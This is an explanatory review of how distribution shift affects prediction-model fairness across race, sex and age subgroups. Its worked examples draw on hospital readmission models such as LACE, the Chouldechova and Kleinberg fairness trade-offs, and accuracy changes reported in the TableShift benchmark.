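# Fairness and sensitive attributes under distribution shift

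## Background on subgroups, performance measures and distribution shift

A prediction model estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as a return to hospital or an income above $50,000, from that person's records. Its developers fit it to data from one population, the source, and other people often use it on a different one, the target. Distribution shift is any difference between the two populations in the distribution of attributes, features and outcomes. Race, sex and age are sensitive attributes, personal characteristics on which law or ethics restricts discrimination. People who share one of these characteristics form a subgroup. After a shift, a model can perform worse for a subgroup while its average performance barely changes.

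Suppose a hospital adopts a model that predicts the risk of an unplanned return within 30 days of discharge, and the model was trained on patients who were younger than this hospital's and mostly White. Patients with high scores get extra help, which according to *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies* can include a clinic visit within seven days, a home nurse and phone calls to check symptoms. The scores may be too low for older or Black patients, so that people who are about to fall ill again go home without this help. The scores may also be too high, in which case nurses visit people who would have been fine, and those patients attend appointments they did not need. Even a correct ranking by risk does not show who would benefit from a given intervention, as Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*.

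The LACE index, which scores patients' risk of hospital readmission, has been applied to patients much older than those it was developed on. It gives points for length of stay, acuity of admission, comorbidities and recent emergency visits. The patients in the original study had a mean age of about 61. Sun, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of 30-Day Readmission in Hospitalized Older Adults*, applied the index to 1,509 patients on a geriatric ward in Taiwan, where the mean age was 80. The C-statistic, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.59, compared with 0.68 in the original study. The usual cut-off for high risk is 10 points. The median score on this ward was 11, so that cut-off would flag at least half the patients, although only 15.4% were readmitted. A cut-off of 16 would identify only 40 of the 233 patients who were readmitted. Age alone may not explain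 the poorer performance, since these patients were also sicker and stayed longer, and within the ward the index ranked patients over 85 no worse than the rest.

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) examined 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida. In Maryland, LACE failed to flag 72% of the White patients who were readmitted and 63% of the Black patients who were. It wrongly flagged 11% of White and 16% of Black patients who were not readmitted. White patients therefore seemed more likely to miss out on care, a result the researchers had not expected and advise against taking at face value. Black patients had more comorbidities and longer stays, and some of the apparent false alarms may be people who needed to come back but put off care or could not get it. If a hospital cut follow-up for Black patients because of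 their higher false alarm rate, it would be reducing care for a sicker group.

We should expect a model's performance to vary between places. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, attribute this variation to differences in care, patients and local definitions, and they think it is misleading to call a model "validated" just because one validation study exists. Validation studies may also omit comparisons between subgroups. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* found that the external validations of LACE and three other readmission models had covered various hospital systems and countries, but none had compared Black with White patients.

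### Notation and performance measures

X denotes the features (laboratory results, length of stay, schooling), A the sensitive attribute, and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 when it occurs. The model computes a risk score R, and the hospital flags a patient when R reaches a threshold τ. This notation follows Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. A group-blind model computes R from X alone, while a group-aware model also uses A. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* calls the two versions "race-neutral" and "race-sensitive", though "neutral" is a strong term for a model whose other features may be correlated with race. US discrimination law separately distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from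 disparate impact (a neutral practice that burdens one group more without adequate justification).

Suppose the hospital discharges 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients. For simplicity, suppose also that the model gives only two scores, 10% and 40%, and that the threshold is 25%.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Score 40% (flagged), returned | 80 | 200 |
| Score 40% (flagged), did not return | 120 | 300 |
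| Score 10% (not flagged), returned | 80 | 50 |
| Score 10% (not flagged), did not return | 720 | 450 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (true positive rate) | share flagged among those who returned | 80/160 = 50% | 200/250 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 1 − sensitivity | 50% | 20% |
| Specificity | share not flagged among those who did not return | 720/840 = 86% | 450/750 = 60% |
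| False positive rate | 1 − specificity | 14% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | share who returned among those flagged | 80/200 = 40% | 200/500 = 40% |
| Accuracy | share of all patients whom the model classified correctly | 80% | 65% |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. It is perfect in both subgroups, because in each one 40% of the patients with a 40% score returned, as did 10% of those with a 10% score. The C-statistic (also called AUC or AUROC) is the chance that a random patient who returned has a higher score than a random patient who did not, counting ties as half. It is 0.68 for the younger patients and 0.70 for the older.

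Accuracy is a misleading measure in this example. It makes the model look better for younger patients, even though the model misses half of their returns, and a model that flagged nobody would score even higher, at 84% for younger patients and 75% for older ones. The same problem occurs in real data. UCI Adult, drawn from a 1994 US census survey, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. More than 300 fairness papers had used it by the time *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) criticized it. A standard model was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. But $50,000 was at the 88th percentile of Black incomes and the 89th of women's, so predicting "below" for everyone in either group would have been right almost nine times in ten.

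### Three fairness criteria and why they conflict

Demographic parity requires the same share of each subgroup to be above the threshold. The example does not satisfy it, because 20% of younger patients and 50% of older patients are flagged. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across subgroups, and the example does not satisfy it either. Equal calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same observed risk in every subgroup, which is true in the example.

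A better model would not rescue all three, because 16% of the younger patients returned and 25% of the older. Even perfect prediction, which would satisfy equalized odds and equal calibration, would flag exactly those shares and so fail demographic parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties the error rates to the prevalence p, the share of a subgroup with the outcome:

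$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. If PPV stays at 40% in both subgroups and a model's FNR is 50% in both, its FPR has to be 14% for the younger patients and 25% for the older. Chouldechova's own example was COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant reoffends. ProPublica criticized it for having unequal error rates between Black and White defendants, and its maker, Northpointe, defended it by saying its predictive value was equal for both groups. Because recorded reoffending was 51% among the Black defendants and 39% among the White, both sides could be right about the numbers.

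Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that needs no threshold. Calibration makes the average score in a subgroup equal to its prevalence, p. Suppose that in both subgroups, people with the outcome have an average score of a and people without it have an average score of b. Then p = pa + (1 − p)b. Unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0), only one value of p solves this equation for given a and b, so two subgroups with different prevalence cannot both satisfy it.

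The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds is simpler. The share of a subgroup that is flagged is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. If each rate is the same across subgroups but p differs, the flagged shares can be equal only when TPR equals FPR, in which case a flag carries no information about who will return.

Someone therefore has to choose among fairness measures, and *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) states that this choice is normative and that its theorems do not settle it. For example, Wang and colleagues see little meaning in demographic parity for readmission, because readmission rates themselves differ between groups. But the 2026 paper also warns practitioners against using unequal prevalence to excuse unfairness that has other causes.

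### Four kinds of shift

**Composition shift** is a change in P(A), the share of each subgroup. In the pure case, nothing changes within the subgroups. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) moved a model that predicts long intensive-care stays from a hospital's general units to its cardiac units, and the share of men rose from 50% to 65%. Researchers can produce the pure case by reweighting census data. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) does this with the Adult records, changing the subgroups' shares while keeping the model fixed.

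Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of the features changes but P(Y|X), the risk given the features, stays the same. The median stay was 10 days on the Taiwanese ward and 5 in the original LACE study. This would be covariate shift if patients with the same length of stay and the same illnesses had the same risk in both places. Moving a census income model from a state with few graduates to one with many would also be covariate shift, provided that people with the same schooling, job and hours were equally likely to earn more than $50,000 in both states.

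**Prevalence shift**, often called label shift, changes how common the outcome is but leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. Schrouff and colleagues applied a skin-condition model from the United States in Colombia, where actinic keratosis made up a larger share of cases among women over 65 and eczema a smaller share. This would be a pure prevalence shift only if each condition looked the same in photographs from both countries. An employment model built on census data would face the same kind of shift in a recession if the people in work and the people out of work each kept their previous mix of age and schooling, which rarely happens.

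**Outcome shift**, or concept shift, is a change in P(Y|X). For example, patients with identical records will return less often to a hospital with a good follow-up programme. The clearest case in census data is probably the task of predicting whether a low-income adult under 65 has public health insurance, which Ding and colleagues built from the American Community Survey. States set different rules for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, so two people with the same survey answers can differ in coverage because of where they live.

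These definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule, a prevalence shift also changes the risk at given features. If returns among the younger patients rose from 16% to 25% with P(X|Y) fixed, a score of 40% should become about 54%, while sensitivity and specificity would not change. Composition shift can also look like outcome shift if A is left out, because the pooled risk at a given X depends on the mix of subgroups. *LACE index predicts age-specific unplanned readmissions and mortality after hospital discharge* shows how much the relationship between features and risk can differ between subgroups. Compared with a score of 0–4, a LACE score of 10 or more was associated with 16 times the odds of death within six months at ages 18 to 49, and 2.3 times at 80 and over.

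Real shifts usually combine several kinds. In the skin-condition case, Schrouff and colleagues found changes in patients' ages, in the conditions and in the images. In intensive care, sex, age, comorbidities and treatments all differed, probably because the reason for admission, which was not an input to the model, drives most of the other differences. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that missing variables like this are a common source of outcome shift in tabular data. They may help explain why Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found outcome shift to be the most prevalent kind across five tabular datasets, while benchmarks had mostly focused on covariate shift.

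### What recorded race, sex and age measure

The discussion above assumes that A is known, but in practice A is a value that someone recorded in a database. In the dermatology study, clinicians recorded most of the entries for sex in the American data, while the Colombian patients reported their own. Even a comparison between men in the two datasets therefore uses two definitions of sex.

Race is a harder case because it stands in for factors such as insurance, neighbourhood, quality of the local hospital and past treatment by doctors, and what it stands in for can change from one place to the next while the label stays the same. Wang and colleagues describe race as a social classification, not the driver of the differences they measured.

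Racial and ethnic categories also vary. The hospital data from Maryland and Florida combine race and ethnicity in one variable. In Florida, "Other" covered 18.3% of discharges, more than the 16.6% for Black patients, but the study's racial comparison excluded this group. The colorectal cancer study groups Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients together. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, an intensive-care study, the test data included 895 Black patients and 1,826 of "Other or Unknown" race, and calibration was off in opposite directions for the two groups. A hospital can investigate the result for Black patients, but it is hard to know what to do about the result for "Other or Unknown", since nobody can say who these patients are. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a similar case among 112,077 colorectal cancer patients, where readmission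 models failed a fairness test only for "Other", a category that may have included people whose race the hospital had misclassified.

Age as a measurement means mostly the same thing everywhere, but a readmission model uses it as a rough proxy for characteristics such as frailty. Among the patients on the Taiwanese ward, all 65 or older, age was not associated with readmission, while moderately impaired walking was associated with about 50% higher odds of readmission.

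## How a change in population alters subgroup performance

A model's overall error rate can rise at a new hospital even if its accuracy for every subgroup is unchanged. The overall rate can also stay the same while the model's scores for one subgroup become badly wrong. These effects are easiest to understand by changing one thing at a time, although real populations rarely differ in only one way.

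### Composition shift with a fixed model

Suppose a readmission model misclassifies 10% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. In the source hospital, 90% of patients are younger, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. In the target hospital, half the patients are younger, so the overall error rate rises to 15%, although the error rate for each age group and the 10-point gap between them are unchanged.

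Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, give the general formula. If q is the share of older patients and R an error rate, then

$$R_{\text{target}} - R_{\text{source}} = (q_{\text{target}} - q_{\text{source}})\,(R_{\text{older}} - R_{\text{younger}})$$

which here is 0.4 × 10 points = 4 points. With more than two subgroups, they take the share of people who would have to switch subgroup to turn the source mix into the target mix. The change in overall error cannot exceed that share multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup error rates. The direction matters too. If the target has more of the patients for whom the model works well, overall error falls, and the hospital could easily mistake this for a better model.

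The same arithmetic applies to the share of patients flagged. In the earlier example with two scores, the model flagged 20% of younger patients and 50% of older ones, so each 10-point increase in the share of older patients adds 3 points to the overall share flagged. A hospital with a 90/10 mix of younger and older patients would flag 23%, and one with a 50/50 mix would flag 35%, a large difference for the nurses who make the home visits. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* bases its definition of unfairness on how much the prediction rate moves when the groups' shares change, which increases with the gap between groups. The C-statistic does not follow the formula because it compares pairs of patients, some from different subgroups.

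All of this requires each subgroup to have the same distribution of features and outcomes in the target as in the source. Researchers can arrange this in experiments. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) uses Adult training data in which 10%, 20% or 30% of people are women and test data in which half are, and subsamples so that the distribution of features and income within each sex stays the same. A hospital cannot control who arrives. Suppose 80% of older patients in the source hospital walk unaided and have an error rate of 15%, while the other 20% have an error rate of 40%, which gives the 20% average for older patients. If only 60% of older patients in the target hospital walk unaided, the error rate for older patients becomes 25%, and the overall rate is 17.5% instead of 15%. If neither hospital recorded walking ability, the model would appear to have become worse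 at predicting for older people, even though its error rates for those who walk unaided and those who do not had stayed the same.

An, Ding and colleagues (2022) explain in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* that a hidden factor can change fairness in the same way. Suppose a model satisfies equalized odds among patients who walk unaided, but among the others its true and false positive rates are 20 points higher for one age group. Suppose also, for simplicity, that difficulty walking is equally common in both age groups, whether or not the patients return. In a hospital where 90% of patients walk unaided, the overall gap is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, and the model looks fair. In a hospital where 10% do, the gap is 18 points. A model that satisfied equalized odds among both kinds of patient would have no gap in either hospital. An and colleagues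 consider it harder to transfer fairness when the target contains something that never occurred in the source, such as a new type of equipment, because the source data then give no evidence of how the model will behave.

### The training mix in a group-blind model

The mix of subgroups also affects what a model learns. A group-blind model has to give the same score to everyone with the same features, whatever their subgroup. The best it can do is to predict the average risk among all the people with those features, which is the average of the subgroups' risks weighted by their shares:

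$$E[Y \mid X=x] = \sum_a E[Y \mid X=x, A=a]\; P(A=a \mid X=x)$$

Pfohl and colleagues use the law of total expectation to work out when a group-blind model is also the best model for each subgroup. For example, two subgroups might have the same recorded features but different risks, 10% and 20%.

| Training mix at these features | Prediction for everyone | Subgroup with 10% risk | Subgroup with 20% risk |
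|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11% | 1 point too high | 9 points too low |
| 50/50 | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15% | 5 points too high | 5 points too low |

The prediction is wrong for everyone in both rows. The two errors always add up to 10 points, the difference between the subgroups' risks, so balancing the training data only moves error from one subgroup to the other. The effect on patients depends on the threshold. If the hospital flags patients at 12%, the model trained on the 90/10 mix flags nobody with these features, including people whose risk is 20%, while the model trained on the 50/50 mix flags all of them, including people whose risk is 10%.

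Suppose the hospital trains the model on the 90/10 mix and applies it to 1,000 patients with these features, half from each subgroup. The model predicts 110 returns, but 150 patients return. The risk within each subgroup has not changed, but an analyst who checked only the pooled figures might conclude that patients in the target were at higher risk than similar patients in the source. The model predicts 55 returns in each subgroup, but 50 patients return in one and 100 in the other, so nearly all the harm falls on the higher-risk subgroup.

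The weights in the formula are P(A|X), each subgroup's share of the people with particular features, which can be very different from its share of the whole population. If a subgroup makes up 10% of all patients but is nine times as likely as the rest to have a certain combination of illnesses, then it makes up half of the patients with that combination. A single model's predictions for a minority can therefore be far too low at some feature values and only slightly too low at others. The weights can also change if the distribution of features within subgroups changes, even if the subgroups' overall shares stay the same.

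The training mix has little or no effect on the ideal group-blind model in two situations. In the first, people with the same features have the same risk in every subgroup, so averaging across subgroups gives that same risk whatever the mix. In the second, the features almost reveal the subgroup, so P(A|X) is close to 1 for one subgroup and close to 0 for the rest, and the model predicts nearly the same risks as it would if A were an input. Leaving race out of a model with many features correlated with race may therefore change its predictions little.

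In census data, how much this matters seems to depend on the task. Pfohl and colleagues trained group-blind models on two tasks from the American Community Survey and compared calibration across racial and ethnic groups. For public health insurance, they found evidence that the same score corresponded to different observed rates for nearly all the groups. For income, they found it only for the group labeled "Other". The miscalibration was minor in both tasks.

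The mixture formula can produce much worse results when a feature has opposite meanings in two subgroups. Kim and colleagues analyse a feature that always matches the outcome in one subgroup and always contradicts it in the other. If the model has no other information and 90% of the training data come from the first subgroup, it predicts a 90% risk when the feature is present and 10% when it is absent. With a threshold of 50%, it classifies everyone in the large subgroup correctly and everyone in the small one wrongly. Kim and colleagues also prove that if a model minimizes average loss, the small subgroup's loss minus the large subgroup's never shrinks as the training data become more unbalanced.

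TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, was tested in a simulation with two large and two small groups. The large groups made up 90% of the training data, and all four were equally common in the test data. The simulation changed only the groups' shares and left each group's distribution fixed. Mean accuracy across the groups was about 66%, but accuracy in the worst group was about 31%.

This case was designed to be unfavourable, and in other cases unbalanced training data can do little harm. In the Adult experiment with 30% women in training and 50% in testing, *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* reports 82.9% accuracy for an ordinary model and 83.1% for one trained on data reweighted to the target mix. However, overall accuracy is a weak measure on Adult because so few women in the data earn more than $50,000.

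An ideal group-aware model would predict 10% for one subgroup and 20% for the other, whatever the training mix. Pfohl and colleagues show that such a model stays correct when the source and target differ only because people entered the source data at different rates depending on A. In practice, a developer with few patients from the smaller subgroup may estimate its 20% risk poorly, so the training mix can still affect a group-aware model.

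### Prevalence shift within a subgroup

Suppose next that the prevalence of the outcome in one subgroup rises from 10% to 20%, while the patients who return, and those who do not, have the same features as before. The model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80.

| Per 1,000 patients in the subgroup | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged and returned | 80 | 160 |
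| Flagged but did not return | 180 | 160 |
| Share flagged | 26% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 80/260 = 31% | 160/320 = 50% |
| Misclassified | 20 + 180 = 200 | 40 + 160 = 200 |

The error rate is 20% in both columns. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives accuracy as (sensitivity − specificity) × prevalence + specificity, so prevalence does not affect accuracy when sensitivity and specificity are equal. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see no change, even though twice as many patients were returning and the model was missing 40 of them instead of 20.

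*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* contains the general result. It assumes that P(X|Y, A) is the same in source and target, while P(Y = 1|A) may change by a different amount in each subgroup. For a fixed model f and threshold τ, the true positive rate in subgroup a is

$$\text{TPR}_a = P(f(X,a) \ge \tau \mid Y=1, A=a)$$

In this expression, only the distribution of X among people in subgroup a who have the outcome could vary between populations, and the assumption fixes that distribution. The same reasoning with Y = 0 shows that the false positive rate is also fixed. Both rates therefore stay the same across populations for every subgroup, and so does the equalized odds gap, whatever its size. Each subgroup's C-statistic also stays the same.

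Demographic parity has no such protection. With p again standing for prevalence, the earlier formula for the share flagged becomes

$$\text{FPR} + p\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

The share flagged is linear in p. In the example, its slope is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so a 10-point rise in prevalence adds 6 points to the share flagged. If another subgroup started with the same rates and its prevalence stayed at 10%, a model that had satisfied demographic parity would now have a 6-point gap between the two subgroups.

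Positive predictive value changes even more, and not in a straight line:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The odds that a flagged patient returns are the odds before flagging multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is 4 here. At 10% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. At 20%, they rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. The two subgroups' predictive values, which were equal before the shift, now differ by 19 points. Risk scores also become too low, as in the earlier example of a prevalence shift, but a hospital can correct them and reset the thresholds once it knows the new prevalence.

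When prevalence changes, a hospital should not expect a model to preserve either demographic parity or equal predictive value, because each requires the changes in the two subgroups to match in a specific way. The paper proves that a model that does better than chance in both subgroups preserves demographic parity only if the changes in prevalence are inversely proportional to the slopes. With slopes of 0.60 and 0.30, a 10-point rise in the first subgroup would have to coincide with a 20-point rise in the second. With equal slopes, both subgroups would need the same change in percentage points. Equal predictive value is preserved only if the odds of the outcome change by the same factor in both subgroups. If prevalence rises from 10% to 20% in one subgroup, another that started at 30% would have to reach 40% to preserve demographic parity (given equal slopes), but about 49% to preserve equal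 predictive value.

The paper's experiments match the algebra. In synthetic data, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 for every change in prevalence, while the demographic parity gap ranged from near zero to more than 0.2. In the Adult data, a model without adjustment had a demographic parity gap of 15 points when the share of high earners was 20% in one sex and 25% in the other, and 22 points when the shares were 8% and 45%. But the researchers created these shifts by resampling people within each combination of sex and income, which guarantees a pure prevalence shift, so the experiments are not evidence that real changes in prevalence are pure.

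There is good reason to doubt that they usually are. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found, in a large sample of diagnostic accuracy studies, that higher prevalence was associated with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Under a pure prevalence shift, neither should change. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review in which, where the association was statistically significant, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence. At the 0.5% rate, the 10-point rise in the example would reduce specificity from 80% to about 75%. The model would then flag 36% of the subgroup instead of 32%, and predictive value would be 44% instead of 50%.

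A likely explanation is that people with the outcome and people without it are both mixed groups. Where a disease is more common, the people who have it may be more severely ill, and the people who do not may have more symptoms that resemble it. In the same article's example, exercise tests for coronary artery disease had a TPR/FPR ratio of 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100–140 mm Hg and 3.8 in those with 141–240. If the mix of blood pressures changed along with the prevalence, sensitivity or specificity would change too. Equalized odds is therefore more robust to changes in prevalence than demographic parity is, but the theorem does not remove the need to check the error rates.

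### Covariate and outcome shift within a subgroup

The examples of the last two changes use the 1,000 younger patients from the earlier table, of whom 200 had a score of 40% and 800 had a score of 10%. The threshold is 25%. An example of covariate shift is a target hospital where younger patients are sicker, so 400 of them have the high score, but the scores are still correct. An example of outcome shift is a target hospital where the patients have the same features as in the source, but a follow-up programme lowers the risk of those with the high score from 40% to 20%.

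| Younger patients | Source | Covariate shift | Outcome shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80/160 = 50% | 160/220 = 73% | 40/120 = 33% |
| False positive rate | 120/840 = 14% | 240/780 = 31% | 160/880 = 18% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Error rate | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| Scores calibrated? | Yes | Yes | No |

Under covariate shift, the scores estimate risk as well as before, but the error rate is 50% higher. It rises only because the population includes more patients with a 40% risk, and a yes-or-no prediction is wrong more often for them than for patients with a 10% risk.

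Among older patients sensitivity was 80%, so if nothing changes for them, the sensitivity gap shrinks from 30 points to 7, and the gap in false positive rates shrinks from 26 points to 9. The model appears much fairer in this hospital only because the younger patients there are now more like the older ones. With a different starting point, the same kind of shift could just as easily open a gap.

Outcome shift does more damage because it makes the scores wrong. The model still flags 20% of younger patients, so the demographic parity gap does not change, and a hospital that monitored only the share flagged would have no warning. But the predictive value of a flag has halved, and the sensitivity gap with older patients has grown from 30 points to 47. The cause in this example is better care, so a fairness measure can worsen without patients being worse off.

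van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, links these patterns to the direction of cause and effect. A prognostic model usually predicts an outcome from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. If hospitals differ in how common those causes are, P(Y|X) stays fixed, so calibration carries over while sensitivity, specificity and the C-statistic change. A diagnostic model usually predicts a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. If hospitals differ in how common the disease is, P(X|Y) stays fixed, and the pattern is reversed.

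The calibration result holds only if the target contains no feature values that were absent from the source and the model was calibrated at every feature value, not only on average. If the model's predictions were accurate for short stays but 5 points too low for long ones, its average calibration would be worse at a hospital with more long stays.

Van Amsterdam tested the theory on a review of cardiovascular prediction models, which covered 1,170 external validations of 342 models. Changes in the C-statistic between the original study and the validation had a variance about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This fits the theory, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic, with 16 validations between them. The review also had no figures on calibration, so half of the prediction remains untested. Many real models also mix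 causes and effects, as a readmission model that uses age, past illnesses and current laboratory results probably does.

### Conditions under which performance carries over

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) sets out what must stay the same for each measure to transfer, and Schrouff and colleagues apply these conditions to medical data. Let D indicate the hospital (0 for source, 1 for target), and let V be the model's inputs (X for a group-blind model, both X and A for a group-aware one). The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the variables after the bar are held fixed.

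| Measure | Carries over if | In plain words | Shift within a subgroup that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at given inputs | $Y \perp D \mid V$ | Patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both hospitals | Covariate shift |
| Demographic parity gap | $V \perp D \mid A$ | Within each subgroup, patients have the same mix of inputs in both hospitals | Outcome shift with unchanged features |
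| Equalized odds gap | $V \perp D \mid Y, A$ | Within each subgroup, the patients who return have the same mix of inputs in both hospitals, and so do those who do not return | Prevalence shift |

The condition for the error rate fixes the error among patients with the same inputs, but the average over all patients can still change. In the covariate shift example, the model is wrong for 60% of younger patients with the high score and 10% of those with the low score, in both hospitals. The average for this group is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% in the source, and 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30% in the target. Singh and colleagues show that a hospital can calculate the new average without any outcome data of its own, by weighting each source patient by how common that patient's inputs are in the target relative to the source.

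A group-blind model can also fail this condition under composition shift alone. Among people with the same features, the risk was 11% with a 90/10 group mix and 15% with a 50/50 mix. Including A as an input restores the condition, because the risk is then 10% for one group and 20% for the other in both populations.

These conditions are sufficient, so a gap can also stay the same by coincidence. But they are hard to satisfy together. For a group-aware model whose inputs carry some information about the outcome in every subgroup, any two of the conditions imply the third. For example, if patients in a subgroup have the same mix of inputs in both hospitals, and the same risk at given inputs, then the whole relationship between inputs and outcomes in that subgroup is the same. So unless the change is a pure composition shift, with nothing changing within any subgroup, at most one of the three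 guarantees can hold.

Whether a condition holds also depends on which inputs the model uses. Singh and colleagues give the example of a flu model that uses age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Sites differ in their share of children and in whether patients or clinicians measure temperature. If the model uses temperature, patients with the same recorded values can have different risks at different sites. Without temperature, the sites differ only in their mix of ages, so the conditions for the error rate and for equalized odds both hold, but the model loses a useful symptom.

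A hospital can check the demographic parity condition with unlabelled data, because it involves only the inputs and A. The other two conditions involve Y, so until the hospital has recorded its own outcomes, it has to rely on background knowledge about what is likely to differ.

In the skin-condition case that Schrouff and colleagues examined, none of the conditions held, and the gap in the model's accuracy between age groups was 1.05% on the American data and 12.86% on the Colombian data. In the intensive-care case, they found that the risk of a long stay did not differ significantly between units for patients of the same age and sex with the same illnesses and treatments. But the mix of patients did differ, and fairness again failed to transfer. They adjusted the predictions until the equalized odds gap between age groups was practically zero in the general units, but the same adjustment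 increased the gap from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units.

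## How large the changes have been in health and social-science data

In real data, researchers have measured accuracy losses ranging from about one to more than thirty percentage points. Much of this range comes from differences in how common the outcome is. A model can therefore lose a lot of accuracy without becoming worse at telling people with the outcome from people without it, or lose only a little and still miss nearly everyone who needs help.

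The broadest set of measurements comes from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), which introduced a public benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks drawn from health records, surveys, lending and education. For each task, Gardner and colleagues trained models on one population, then tested them on new people from that population and on people from a different one. They compared 19 methods, including gradient-boosted decision trees (a standard choice for tabular data), neural networks and techniques designed for distribution shift. For the boosted trees, the drop in accuracy ranged from 1.25 percentage points, when an income model moved to a new region of the United States, to 34.5 points, when a model of pupils' answers moved to new schools.

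Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks in which accuracy changed significantly, so these results are not typical of moving a model to new data. When they had no obvious way to divide the data, they chose the division with the largest drop in accuracy. For example, a sepsis model lost no accuracy when they divided patients by hospital, so they divided them by length of stay instead.

### A diabetes model and a shift by race

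One of the 15 tasks involves a shift by race. The data come from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention conducts every year. The model predicts whether a respondent has ever been diagnosed with diabetes, using answers about topics such as general health, weight, cholesterol, smoking, diet, exercise, income and education. Gardner and colleagues trained it on 969,229 White non-Hispanic respondents. They tested it on 121,154 others from the same group and on 209,375 people from all other racial and ethnic groups. They chose this split because health studies often recruit mostly White participants. Race is one of the features, but everyone in the training data has the same value for it, so a model cannot learn how risk differs between groups.

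The boosted trees' accuracy fell by 4.48 points, from about 87.7% for White respondents to 83.2% for everyone else. The other methods did almost the same, at 87.3% to 87.7% for White respondents and 82.6% to 83.3% for everyone else.

But diabetes was also more common in the second population, at 17.4% compared with 12.7%. A model that predicted no diabetes for everyone would have been 87.3% accurate for White respondents and 82.6% for the others, a drop of 4.7 points. The boosted trees beat this constant prediction by only 0.4 points for White respondents and 0.6 points for the others. Five of the techniques designed for distribution shift had the same accuracy as the constant prediction, to the nearest tenth of a point, in both populations.

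This does not prove that the model works equally well for both populations. Suppose its sensitivity is 20% and its specificity 97.5%, giving an accuracy of 87.7% among White respondents. If neither rate changed, the higher prevalence would reduce accuracy to 84.0%. The observed accuracy was 83.2%, so something else, such as lower sensitivity, would have to explain the other 0.8 points. The size of this remainder depends on the assumed rates. The published results for this task include only accuracies, so nobody can repeat the calculation with the real error rates. The target also pools every group except White non-Hispanic people, so a better result for one group could hide a poor result for another.

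### Disability, insurance, education and poverty

Five other tasks in TableShift divide people by a social characteristic. None divides them by sex or directly by age, but two use Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers Americans from the age of 65, so those are partly shifts by age. The table shows accuracy changes for boosted trees, and its last column shows the change for a model that answers "no" for everyone.

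| Outcome | Trained on | Tested on | Frequency of outcome | Change in accuracy | Change for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White non-Hispanic people | All other racial and ethnic groups | 12.7% → 17.4% | −4.5 | −4.7 |
| Public health insurance | People without a disability | People with a disability | 22.4% → 63.6% | −14.5 | −41.2 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Patients without Medicare or Medicaid | Patients with either | 8.5% → 12.4% | −6.3 | −3.9 |
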